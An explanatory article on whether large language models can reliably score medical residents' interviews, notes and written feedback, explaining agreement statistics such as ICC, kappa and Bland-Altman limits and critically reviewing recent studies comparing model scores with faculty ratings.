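# Using large language models to assess residents' clinical skills and give feedback: the evidence and the need for expert review

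## How are residents assessed, and where does a language model fit in?

Residency is the supervised specialty training that doctors enter after medical school. Over several years, senior clinicians watch residents work, rate them, comment on their performance and decide when they may practice with less supervision. Researchers and some residency programs are now trying to use large language models for parts of that work. These are AI systems, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, that learn to read and write from large amounts of text. A model can score the transcript of a patient interview, grade a chart note, turn a supervisor's comments into a competence rating, or draft feedback for the resident. How useful this is depends on the ratings and comments faculty already produce, the evidence behind them, and the decisions they inform.

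### One resident, half a year

In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programs and sets the rules for how they assess residents. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), in force since July 2026, distinguishes formative from summative assessment. Formative assessment monitors a resident's learning and provides feedback to help them improve. Summative assessment compares the resident with the goals of the rotation or program, and programs use it to decide who advances to the next year and who graduates. In practice the two overlap, because an end-of-rotation evaluation serves both purposes.

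On each rotation, a block of weeks on one ward or in one clinic, faculty must observe residents directly, evaluate what they see and give frequent feedback. A rating or comment on a resident's work with real patients is called a workplace-based assessment. It often covers one entrustable professional activity, a unit of clinical work (such as managing an acutely ill patient) that a trainee may do with less supervision once judged ready. According to *Doing well*, a study of such assessments in operating rooms, the education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced the idea in 2005 to help supervisors decide when to trust a trainee with a task.

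Faculty usually assess these activities by watching residents perform them. A 2026 systematic review, *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, found that 213 of the studies it covered (44.6%) used faculty observation. The most common tools were entrustment scales, which record how much supervision a trainee needs, and rubrics, which list the items to rate and describe each score level. Only 12.8% of the studies mentioned any effort to validate the tool, so when a study scores a model by how closely it matches faculty ratings, those ratings may come from an unvalidated tool.

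During the half-year, the resident may also sit an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of timed stations, often with an actor playing the patient. *Feedback in an Entrustment-Based Objective Structured Clinical Examination* (Nguyen-Tri et al., 2024) describes one at Laval University in Quebec. Sixty-seven internal medicine residents in their second or third year went through ten stations, seven of which tested an entrustable professional activity. At each of those seven, an examiner scored the resident on either a checklist of about 20 items or a three-point scale from "nonautonomous" to "autonomous", then gave two minutes of spoken feedback.

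The feedback was good but incomplete. Two clinician-educators, who did not know which form the examiner had used, listened to recordings of the feedback and rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average for describing the performance and tying a suggestion to it. Examiners mentioned 61% of the competencies that the stations targeted and 46% of the task-specific abilities, whichever form they had filled in. The examiners were volunteers who had watched a training video, so everyday feedback may well cover less. The examination was formative and had no consequences of its own, but the results still went to the committee that judges each resident's progress.

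Between these formal assessments, residents write notes every day. These notes are about the closest thing to a written record of a resident's reasoning, and ACGME expects residents to keep thorough, timely records. But systematic grading of notes appears to be rare. Only 7.1% of the studies in the 2026 review used chart audits.

When a rotation ends, a faculty assessor documents an evaluation, typically ratings and a few sentences of written feedback. On rotations longer than three months, the assessor does this at least every three months. The program must also collect evaluations from others, such as peers, patients, other staff and the residents themselves.

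By December all of it reaches the competency committee, which includes at least three of the program's faculty and must review every resident's evaluations at least twice a year. The committee places the resident on the Milestones, the five-level descriptions of competence that US programs use to report progress. They cover patient care, medical knowledge, communication, professionalism, learning from one's own practice, and working within a health system. (Canadian programs use the same word for smaller indicators, such as choosing the right investigations.) The committee then advises the program director, who makes the final decisions on evaluation and promotion. The director or a designee discusses the results with the resident, and at least once a year the program must make a summative judgment of whether the resident is ready for the next year of training. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements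 (Residency)* (2026), a proposed revision that would take effect in July 2028, would keep direct observation, the committee, and the director's final responsibility.

### Why programs want help

Supervisors may observe residents far less than the rule on direct observation requires. Zaid, Ojeda and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Examination Practices of Internal Medicine Residents*, surveyed residents in one Philadelphia program between September 2025 and March 2026. Of the 59 who answered the question, 48 (81%) said that supervisors rarely watched them examine patients in their clinic. First-year residents reported being watched no more often than senior residents. Asked what limits bedside teaching, 55 of 57 residents chose lack of time. These are self-reports from one setting in one program, so the exact percentage should not be applied elsewhere. Still, they fit a wider concern raised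 by Garibaldi, Hollon and colleagues in *How Data Analytics Can Be Leveraged to Enhance Graduate Clinical Skills Education*. Internal medicine residents may spend little time with patients at all, which leaves few chances to observe them and may leave committees with thin or misleading data.

The other complaint is paperwork, though the best-known estimate of the time it takes is lower than one might expect. *Analyzing the Administrative Burden of Competency Based Medical Education* (2022), a Canadian study, found from 18 months of data that faculty took a mean of 3 minutes and 6 seconds to complete each form for an entrustable professional activity. With 12 residents, three forms per resident per week and an even spread across staff, that came to about six forms, or an extra 18 minutes, per staff member every four weeks.

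Other researchers disagree about how heavy a burden such figures represent. *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*, a 2026 study of automated scoring, cites the 18 minutes as part of a substantial drain on faculty time. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology*, a review from the same year, cites a three-minute average from a radiology program and calls the burden manageable if programs design the system sensibly. The anesthesiology review seems more accurate about the form alone, since 18 minutes a month is not what exhausts people. But that figure leaves out the time spent watching the resident, talking afterwards, and reading what everyone else has written.

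Committees can have a lot to read. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* analyzed a nationwide platform for ear, nose and throat training that held 45,526 assessments of 466 residents. Residents had an average of 98 assessments from a median of nine faculty raters, but one resident had a single assessment and another had 501. The anesthesiology review describes a Swiss analysis in which about 12 assessments, spread over three activities and four supervisors, were enough for a reasonably dependable score. Many residents in the nationwide data therefore had far more ratings than a dependable score may need, while a few had almost none. Committees have to interpret both the large and the sparse records, and Garibaldi and colleagues warn that the mental load can lead to decision fatigue, groupthink and bias.

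A language model may reduce a committee's reading by condensing a hundred comments into a page, but this doesn't solve the separate problem of residents being observed too little.

### What a scoring system does

Suppose that at an OSCE station a resident interviews an actor with abdominal pain, and that the rubric includes the item "asks for imaging". An automated system would usually get from the conversation to a score like this:

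1. A microphone or camera records the encounter. If the "patient" is itself a chatbot, a text of the conversation may already exist.
2. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio and labels who is speaking. Tone of voice and anything the resident does with their hands mostly disappear at this point. A misheard drug name, or a lost "not", carries through to every later step.
3. Staff or software remove names, dates and other details that could identify the patient or the resident. This matters most when the model runs on an outside company's servers.
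4. The system combines the transcript and the rubric in a prompt, the block of text that the model receives. The prompt also holds instructions, for example to score each item separately, quote the line that supports the score, and give a reason.
5. The model returns a score for each item with its reasons. For the imaging item it might award the point and quote the sentence in which the resident asks for an ultrasound.
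6. The program either releases the result straight to the trainee or sends it for expert review, in which a qualified clinician checks it, and can change it, before anyone uses it.

The reasons in step 5 are useful because a reviewer can check whether the quoted line exists. But the same model generates these reasons, and they may not accurately describe how it arrived at the score.

A similar process can start from written records instead of a recording. In May 2026 emergency medicine educators presented *From Data to Dialogue* (2026), a system for drafting a competency committee's letters to residents about their progress. The program gathers written evaluations, procedure logs, conference attendance and the committee's discussion notes, removes identifying details and sorts the material by area of competence. Using structured prompts, the model then identifies recurring themes, strengths,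 areas for growth and links to the Milestones, and drafts a letter. Faculty must review the draft and can rewrite any of it, and the letter includes a standard statement that AI helped. The presenters reported a "substantial reduction" in faculty time and said that residents found the letters clearer. Their abstract doesn't give the time saved or the number of residents, and it has no comparison group, so it is better evidence that the workflow is feasible than of how much work it saves.

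### Prompted models and trained models

The steps above use a general model without training it further on the program's own data. The prompt includes the rubric and perhaps a few scored examples, but the model's internal settings stay as the developer left them. A program can start this way with very little data.

The alternative is to train a model on locally rated examples. Developers collect past comments or performances with their faculty ratings, adjust the model until its output matches those ratings, then test it on new examples. Researchers did this with smaller language-processing programs well before today's chatbots. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 102 studies of AI in residency training from searches up to February 2024, including several of this type. In one, a team led by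 Ötleş trained software to sort written feedback from three surgical residencies by quality. It was right 83% of the time with two categories and 64% with four. In another, a team led by Abbott used comments and other data on 24 surgical residents to estimate the ratings their competency committee would give.

Which approach is better depends partly on how trustworthy the local ratings are. A trained model learns the faults in those ratings too, so if faculty in one program are lenient, a model that fits their ratings well will also be lenient. A prompted model does not inherit that leniency directly, but its standard for "competent" comes from the wording of the rubric and the general text it was trained on, and may not match what the faculty had in mind. Results for one approach are weak evidence about the other, even when both are described as "AI".

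### Four different jobs

"AI assessment" also covers four jobs that have less in common than the phrase implies.

A language model can score a resident's performance by reading a transcript, or in some systems analyzing video, and filling in a rubric much as an OSCE examiner would. A separate task is scoring the resident's own writing, where the model might check a chart note for a justified diagnosis, for instance. In both cases the model works from what the resident said, did or wrote, so it can give a program evidence that no faculty member had time to gather.

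Converting comments into ratings is a different task, in which the model uses faculty's written comments about a resident to propose a milestone level or an entrustment rating. Those comments are its only information about the resident. If faculty write "doing well, keep reading" ten times, the model has little to base a rating on, and a rating that looks certain would hide that.

The last job is writing feedback, which a model can base on a transcript, a note or a set of comments. The output is prose for the resident instead of a score, and it needs separate tests of whether it is accurate and whether residents learn from it.

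None of the four fully addresses the complaint from the Philadelphia residents, who wanted someone to watch them examine patients. A transcript captures little of an examination. Video might eventually help. For now, Garibaldi and colleagues argue that AI-based analysis should complement bedside assessment, not replace it.

### How widely programs use these tools

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report what share of residency programs use a language model for any of the four jobs. There is evidence of interest, including conference presentations like the one on committee letters. A workshop for internal medicine educators, *Smarter Evaluations, Stronger Residents*, offered to show program directors how to use language models to improve their evaluation forms. Its rationale was that many assessors find the current forms too long or hard to interpret. Using a model to help write the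 questions on a form is much less risky than having it answer them.

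## What does agreement with faculty measure?

Researchers usually test a model by comparing its scores with those that faculty gave the same residents, treating the faculty scores as the reference standard that the model should match. How strongly high agreement shows that the model works depends on which statistic the researchers chose and how good the faculty scores were.

### Five residents and a generous model

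Suppose faculty give five residents 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 on an examination with a pass mark of 70, and a model scores each resident 14 points higher. Faculty fail two residents, but the model passes all five. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, the highest possible, while Cohen's kappa for the pass/fail decisions is 0, which means they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Statistic | Value in the example | What it responds to |
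|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.0 | Whether the pairs of scores lie on a straight line |
| ICC, consistency version | 1.0 | Whether the gap between the two scores varies from resident to resident |
| ICC, absolute-agreement version | 0.39 | Whether each resident gets the same score from both |
| Concordance coefficient | 0.34 | Whether each resident gets the same score from both |
| Bias, with limits of agreement | 14 points, with both limits at 14 | How many points apart the scores are |
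| Raw pass/fail agreement | 60% | How often the decisions match |
| Kappa for pass/fail | 0 | How often the decisions match, beyond chance |

Correlation is 1.0 whenever the pairs of scores fall on any rising straight line, so adding 14 points to all of one rater's scores, or doubling them, doesn't change it. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, showed how misleading this can be with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people the correlation was 0.94, yet the meters could differ by nearly 80 litres a minute in either direction, too much for clinical use. They also dismissed the significance test often reported with a correlation, since it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated. For the same reason, a small p-value for a model's correlation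 with faculty is weak evidence of agreement.

Their alternative is to subtract one score from the other for each resident. The average difference is the bias, and the limits of agreement are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between the limits. Both the bias and the limits are in points on the original scale, so a program director can compare them with the gap between a typical resident's score and the pass mark.

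In the example the bias is 14 and the limits have no width, because the error is identical every time. This is easily corrected, since subtracting 14 from each of the model's scores makes them match the faculty scores exactly. A model with no bias can be much worse. If a second model gave the five residents 70, 55, 70, 85 and 70, its average would be the same as the faculty average, but it would be 10 points out for four of the five, and the limits would run from about −20 to +20. A resident can therefore learn very little about their own score from a finding that average AI and faculty scores "did not differ".

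*Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains that the method assumes the bias and the spread stay the same along the whole scale. A model that scores weak residents too high and strong ones too low could have an average bias near zero while misjudging the weak residents, whom a program most needs to identify. Small samples also make the limits of agreement uncertain. With 17 people, Bland and Altman's lower limit of about −80 had a confidence interval from −114 to −45.

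### Putting agreement into one number

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between residents, with disagreement between raters making up the rest. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters (bias), while its absolute-agreement version counts that gap as error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. When there is bias, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both versions, because a consistency figure well above the absolute-agreement figure is a sign of bias. If a paper reports a single ICC without naming the form, a model that scores every resident too high by the same amount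 could appear to agree perfectly with faculty.

Koo and Li suggest calling intraclass correlations below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They apply these labels to the whole confidence interval and say that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists. Many papers quote such labels anyway, but a "good" value isn't necessarily high enough to justify failing a resident.

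Lin's concordance coefficient always counts a constant gap. The formula is twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. In the example, both variances and the covariance are 50 and the means differ by 14, so the coefficient is 100 / (50 + 50 + 196), or 0.34. (These are population variances, which divide by five. Dividing by four, as the ICC does, gives 0.39 for both.)

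*Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* splits the coefficient into the ordinary correlation and a penalty for differences in average level and spread. The generous model has a perfect correlation and a severe penalty. Another model could have a coefficient of 0.34 with the right average but badly scattered scores. A residency program could correct the first model by subtracting a constant from its scores but could do little to correct the second, so studies need to report both parts alongside the coefficient.

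Kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail. It is the proportion of matching decisions minus the proportion expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the example, faculty pass three of the five residents and the model passes all five, so they agree on three. Kappa is 0 because a model that passes everyone would match faculty on three of the five regardless of what it read.

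Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared invented tables in which two raters agreed on 85% of cases. Kappa was 0.70 when the two categories were about equally common, but 0.32 when both raters put most cases in one category. Since most residents pass most assessments, a low kappa may reflect only a few errors. Raw agreement, however, can be misleadingly high when most residents pass. If faculty pass 95% of residents, a model that never fails anyone agrees with them 95% of the time. On scales with several ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and so tends to be higher.

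The same ratings can accurately be described as strongly correlated or as mostly mismatched, depending on the statistic chosen. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* compared trainees' ratings of themselves with their supervisors' ratings on a nine-point scale. The correlation was 0.71 and the ICC was 0.67, but the two ratings were identical on only 32% of occasions and within one point on 66%. On average, trainees rated themselves 0.7 points lower than their supervisors did.

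### Faculty disagreement sets a ceiling

All of these statistics treat the faculty score as the correct one. If faculty score the same performance differently, even a perfect model will disagree with some of their scores. Bland and Altman make the same point about measuring instruments, where even a perfect new method will disagree with an old method that is more variable.

A rater's reliability is the share of variation in their scores that reflects real differences between residents. If the rest is random error, a standard result from test theory is that a perfect measure of those differences should correlate with the rater's scores at the square root of the reliability. For a reliability of 0.4, that is about 0.63. A model whose scores correlated at 0.60 with such a rater's might therefore be nearly perfect, and a reader who expected 0.9 would be wrong to dismiss it.

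Averaging several raters' scores raises the highest correlation a measure can be expected to reach with them, because the raters' random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters as *k* times the single-rater reliability, divided by 1 plus (*k* − 1) times that reliability. For five raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.4, that is 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. A perfect measure should then correlate with the average at about 0.88. This is the best argument for testing models against a panel rather than a single supervisor, who is a poor reference standard.

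Two raters who each have a reliability of 0.4 should correlate at only 0.4. A model that correlates with each of them at 0.5 therefore agrees with faculty better than faculty agree with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model may have less random error than one rater and still give scores that are far from residents' true skill.

The ceiling also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's. A model trained on one rater's past scores could exceed 0.63 by reproducing that rater's habits, and averaging five raters' scores does not remove an error that all five share.

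Clinical ratings can have a reliability below 0.4. In the nationwide ear, nose and throat data, *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* attributed 26.9% of the variation in ratings to the resident. Differences in faculty severity accounted for 10.8%, and another 10.4% came from particular raters seeing particular residents differently. The largest share, 40.1%, was specific to the individual encounter. By the square-root rule, a perfect measure of a resident's overall readiness would correlate with one of these ratings at about 0.52. A model that scored the same encounter might correlate more strongly with the rating, since some of that 40.1% reflects how the resident performed that day.

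### Hawks, doves and halos

Some examiners are strict ("hawks") and some are lenient ("doves"). McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured differences in severity between examiners in the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners independently marked every encounter, so any systematic gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. Among 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, differences between candidates accounted for about 87% of the variation that the main factors explained, and examiner severity for 12%. Adjusting for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of all candidates, with 2.6% moving from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail.

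Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, studied an 18-station examination for international medical graduates who want to work in the UK. A single examiner at each station gave a detailed score and an overall grade. After Homer adjusted for the grade, examiner severity accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in scores. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12%, because adjusting for the grade removes most of the difference between candidates. Examiners also differed in how far apart they placed weak and strong candidates, which accounted for another 7%.

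If every station had had a typical examiner, 10.5% of station-level pass/fail decisions would have changed. Over the whole examination the figure was under 4%, because each candidate met many examiners and the strict and lenient ones partly cancelled out. If one model marks all 18 stations and is 14 points too generous, it is likely to be too generous at every station, so averaging across stations will not correct the error.

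The halo effect is a different fault, in which a rater's general impression influences scores on items that should be judged separately. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of a candidate whose good communication raises their marks in other areas.

*Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents* (Chemtob, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in Stanford's anesthesiology program. Rotation directors rated residents on an average of about 18 separate skills. In 208 of 341 completed evaluations (61%), the resident received the same level for every skill. Most of these uniform ratings matched the resident's year of training, so a resident in the second postgraduate year got Level 2 for every skill. Equal ability across skills may explain some of these ratings, but probably not all of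 them. Chemtob and colleagues add that such repetitive ratings inflate estimates of reliability. A model could also predict them easily from little more than the resident's year.

Training can greatly improve agreement between raters. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of ratings of residents' teaching, reports that the ICC rose from 0.04 before training to 0.64 afterwards. A study's human standard may therefore depend as much on rater training as on the raters' seniority.

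### Short written answers are easier to agree on

Human graders agree with one another much more closely on short written answers. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026), two gastroenterologists and a radiologist graded 902 answers that medical students in Paris had written to 12 examination questions, giving each answer 0, half a point or a full point. Intraclass correlations between the graders were 0.90 to 0.92.

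The task explains much of this agreement. All three graders read the same words, had a model answer to compare them with, and chose from three scores. A supervisor watching a resident manage a sick patient has none of these advantages. Scoring short answers is therefore easier than scoring clinical performance, and a model's 0.88 on short answers shouldn't be applied to patient interviews, where human agreement varies more.

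Even here, models did worst where people disagreed. Four of the five questions with the lowest human agreement were also among the hardest for the two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Sidali and colleagues suspect that the questions or the grading instructions were imprecise, a problem that a better model can't do much to fix.

Their comparison also slightly favors the models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an ICC of 0.88 to 0.90, close to the human figures, but it was measured against the majority vote of all three graders, which is more stable than any one grader's scores. The individual graders reached 0.95 to 0.97 against the same vote, but that comparison favors the graders, because each grader's own scores helped determine the majority. A fairer test would compare the model and each grader with the other two graders.

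### Who is in the sample

The mix of residents can change an agreement statistic even when the raters behave in exactly the same way.

The ICC, a measure of reliability, is lower when residents' abilities are similar. Suppose residents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a rater's random error has one of 5. Reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.80. If the same rater scores a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4, reliability falls to 16 / (16 + 25), or 0.39. A model tested on residents from one year of a selective program may look poor for this reason alone. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) cites a review of fetal monitoring studies that found researchers confusing reliability with agreement. In the example above, only reliability falls, because the residents are harder to tell apart while the rater's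 errors stay the same size in points.

Pooling several training years has the opposite effect. If average faculty scores for residents in three training years are 60, 70 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5 within each year, a model could give every resident the average for their year, regardless of performance. Its scores would correlate with faculty scores at about 0.85 but would be no use for deciding which second-year resident needs help.

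Real samples often mix training years. *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees* reports ICCs between 0.65 and 0.97 for raters scoring trainees from the first to the fifth postgraduate year. Senior trainees scored clearly higher than juniors, averaging 17.7 against 14.3 in one scenario. Some of the agreement may come from this gap, and the raters might agree less within a single year. The ear, nose and throat study also cautions that the share of score variation it attributes to residents partly reflects their stage of training. Mixing years is especially likely to inflate agreement in studies that predict milestone levels, because residents are supposed to move up the levels each year. These studies should report results within each year as well as overall.

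### Repeating a score is not the same as getting it right

Researchers also measure a model's repeatability by running it twice on the same material and comparing the scores. Papers sometimes present repeatability beside agreement with faculty as if the two were interchangeable. The generous model in the example could give the same scores every time and still pass two residents whom faculty fail.

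Sidali and colleagues measured both how well each model agreed with itself and how well it agreed with human graders. GPT-5's two runs agreed with each other at an ICC of 0.85 but with the human majority at 0.77 to 0.79, so some of its differences from the graders appeared in both runs. Mistral Pro's two runs agreed with each other at 0.36, less than each agreed with the human majority (0.63 and 0.56). This is roughly what the square-root rule predicts for a very noisy grader, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.60. Each run contained its own random error, whereas the majority vote contained little. These model versions date from July to September 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but self-agreement and agreement with humans will still measure different things.

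### From a score to a decision

Even if a model agrees closely with a well-trained panel within each training year and shows no bias, a program still needs a reason to act on the model's scores. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as an argument from an observed performance to a decision, and a weakness at any step undermines the conclusion. Medical educators usually divide this argument into four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications.

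The scoring step concerns whether the number fairly represents what the resident did in the encounter. Agreement with faculty is mainly evidence about this step, and it is only as good as the faculty scores. A model that reproduced Stanford's uniform ratings would agree very well with the directors but provide little information about 18 separate skills.

Generalization concerns whether the resident would get a similar result with other cases and other raters. Better scoring of one encounter can't show this, because performance varies so much from one encounter to the next. In the ear, nose and throat study, the projected dependability (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.65 for ten ratings spread over three raters, and 0.80 for thirty ratings spread over six raters and more activities and settings.

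Extrapolation concerns whether the score reflects work with real patients. A resident may interview an actor well but struggle on a busy ward, so even perfect agreement between a model and a faculty panel about the interview would not show how the resident performs on the ward.

The last step concerns whether residents who get extra supervision because of their scores needed it, and whether those who advance go on to practice safely. Sidali and colleagues caution that neither high agreement nor strong reproducibility amounts to educational validity, particularly when the stakes are high. Testing this step requires following residents after the decision and comparing their outcomes with their scores.

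## Can a model score a patient interview from its transcript?

A language model can usually tell from a transcript whether a resident asked a particular question. Its judgment of how well the resident ran the interview is less dependable, or at least harder to check. Reported agreement with faculty ranges from an ICC of 0.04 to a correlation of 0.95, and both figures come from studies of residents. Three studies from 2026 include a total of 32 residents, and their conclusions differ widely.

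### Two strict models and two educators who disagreed

*Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 residents in their first or second postgraduate year at a Japanese university. Each resident interviewed two simulated patients, one with abdominal pain and one with chest pain. An actor played one patient and a chatbot played the other. The residents named the physical examinations they wanted instead of performing them, then presented their assessment and plan.

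Two clinical educators read the 40 transcripts and scored six domains, from communication to management, on a scale of 1 to 6. They scored separately, then agreed on final scores. In January 2026 the researchers gave the same Japanese text to GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and each model scored every transcript once.

The ICC with the educators' consensus was 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for Gemini. Both models were much stricter than the educators, whose average score was 5.18, compared with 4.09 for Gemini and 3.68 for GPT-5.2. The widest gap was in management, where the educators averaged 5.20 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.93.

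The two educators had not agreed well with each other either, with an ICC of 0.14 before their discussion. They never gave a transcript the same overall score, and their scores were within a point of each other on fewer than half of the transcripts. One educator scored 1.12 points higher on average, and the average difference regardless of direction was 1.13, so the same educator must have given the higher score nearly every time. Gemini scored 1.09 points below the consensus, which is about the same as the gap between the two educators.

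Apart from strictness, Gemini's scores followed the consensus more closely than GPT-5.2's did, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.31. A rough calculation from the published means and confidence intervals suggests that adding a constant to Gemini's scores would raise its agreement from 0.22 to about 0.6. The same correction would raise GPT-5.2's agreement only to about 0.2, partly because the residents' average scores varied less than half as much under GPT-5.2 as under the educators. A residency program could do little with GPT-5.2's scores because they are nearly the same for everyone. It could probably correct Gemini's strictness, but it would have to test the correction on new transcripts.

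Both models received the full rubric but no scored examples to show what the educators considered good work for a first-year resident. Hirosawa and colleagues conclude that neither model should be a standalone evaluator under these conditions, which seems right. But the study is weak evidence about what a calibrated model could do, and the two educators' scores are an unreliable standard for judging any model because their ICC was 0.14. GPT-4 was too generous in the same group's earlier study of students, so strictness isn't a fixed trait of language models.

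### Seven interviews and a correlation of 0.90

*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*, a study led from Juntendo University in Tokyo, reached a far more optimistic conclusion. Seven participants (two medical students, three first-year residents and two attending physicians) each interviewed an AI-simulated patient whose legs had become weak because of an overactive thyroid. Five physicians scored the transcripts on 25 items, each worth up to 5 points, from the Master Interview Rating Scale, a communication rubric. GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro scored each transcript five times. The paper reports a correlation of 0.90 between o1 Pro's scores and the physicians' scores.

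That correlation appears to be calculated across the 25 rubric items rather than the seven people. The results table lists 25 items, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.96 matches 25 pairs of scores. Seven pairs would give roughly 0.46 to 0.99. A correlation across items shows that o1 Pro and the physicians agreed about which parts of the interview the group did well. It could be high even if the model couldn't tell one participant from another, for example if everyone greeted the patient warmly and forgot to summarize.

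The paper also lists each participant's scores. These give a correlation across participants of about 0.92 for o1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5 Pro, so the headline figure is about the right size. But it is much less certain than the published interval suggests, because the interval across participants is roughly 0.56 to 0.99 for o1 Pro.

The least well-supported claim is that the two models were nearly interchangeable. Their scores correlated at 0.98 across items but only about 0.70 across people, and differed by 12 points for one attending physician. The results also provide little information about residents. The physicians gave their top-scoring resident 53.4 out of 125, but o1 Pro gave the same resident 46.8, level with the lowest.

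The researchers also argue that the models were more reliable than the physicians. Repeat runs agreed at an ICC of 0.77 for o1 Pro and 0.82 for GPT-5 Pro, against 0.38 for the five physicians. But five runs of one model are like one physician scoring the same transcript five times with no memory of the earlier scores, whereas five different physicians also differ in what they think deserves a 3.

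A fair comparison would use repeat scores from one physician, or single scores from five different models. Different models can disagree a great deal. The ICC between GPT-5.2 and Gemini was only 0.28 on the transcripts from Hirosawa and colleagues. The Juntendo comparison also used the consistency version of the ICC for the models and the absolute-agreement version for the physicians, so differences in strictness could lower only the physicians' ICC.

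### Nine urology residents

In the preprint *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Delivering Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Hosseinzadeh, de los Reyes and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4 wrote two urology stations, ran them, and scored nine residents in their third to fifth postgraduate years. Three blinded faculty examiners graded the same performances.

The model's scores were close to faculty's on the second case, averaging 36% against 38%, with a correlation and an ICC of 0.83. On the first case the correlation was higher, at 0.95, but the ICC was 0.70 because the model averaged 65% and faculty 51%. The researchers describe the bias as minimal, but a 14-point gap seems too large for that description. If the pass mark were 60%, a resident with average scores would pass when graded by the model but fail when graded by faculty.

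Subtracting a constant wouldn't solve this, because the gap was 14 points on one case and −2 on the other. A residency program would need some faculty scores for every new case before it could trust the model's absolute scores. The correlations may also be inflated, since the nine residents came from three training years.

### What the larger student studies add

Studies of medical students are mostly larger than studies of residents, and their rubrics tend to be more concrete. But these studies can't show how a model would score a senior resident's interview, where skipping a question may be a sign of good judgment.

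In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 92 fourth-year students in Beijing. Each student spent up to 15 minutes interviewing a voice-based AI patient with fever, diarrhea or a cough. DeepSeek-V3 and one of ten faculty raters each scored the interview out of 100. Agreement between the model and the raters, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.51. The ICC was 0.54 for information gathering, which had about 40 checklist items, and 0.29 for communication, which had 10 broader criteria.

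*Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) reports the closest agreement. In 12 interviews, third-year students saw an actor playing a patient with chest pain. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and one physician marked 55 history items as present or absent, along with 19 items from the part of the visit where the student explained the diagnosis and plan. Each model agreed with the physician at a kappa of 0.89 on the history items. On the diagnosis and plan items, kappa was 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini.

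The study's conditions were unusually favorable. A physician transcribed every recording by hand, a second physician checked the transcripts, and the researchers removed any item on which the actor gave wrong information. A program using automatic transcription of ordinary recordings would probably see somewhat lower agreement.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with human evaluators on 67 recorded practice dialogues from 14 stations. The ICC for the checklist score was 0.41. It rose to 0.85 when the researchers kept only the stations where the student talked to a patient and had no documents to interpret. One likely reason is that a transcript of a student discussing an X-ray doesn't include the X-ray. The human evaluators were also students, so neither figure measures agreement with faculty.

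| Study | Who and what | Model | Human standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirosawa and colleagues | 20 residents, 40 transcripts | GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Consensus of two educators | ICC 0.04 and 0.22 |
| *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* | 7 people, 3 of them residents | GPT-o1 Pro, GPT-5 Pro | Average of five physicians | Correlation across people about 0.92 and 0.83 |
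| Hosseinzadeh and colleagues | 9 residents, two stations | ChatGPT-4 | Three faculty examiners | ICC 0.70 and 0.83 |
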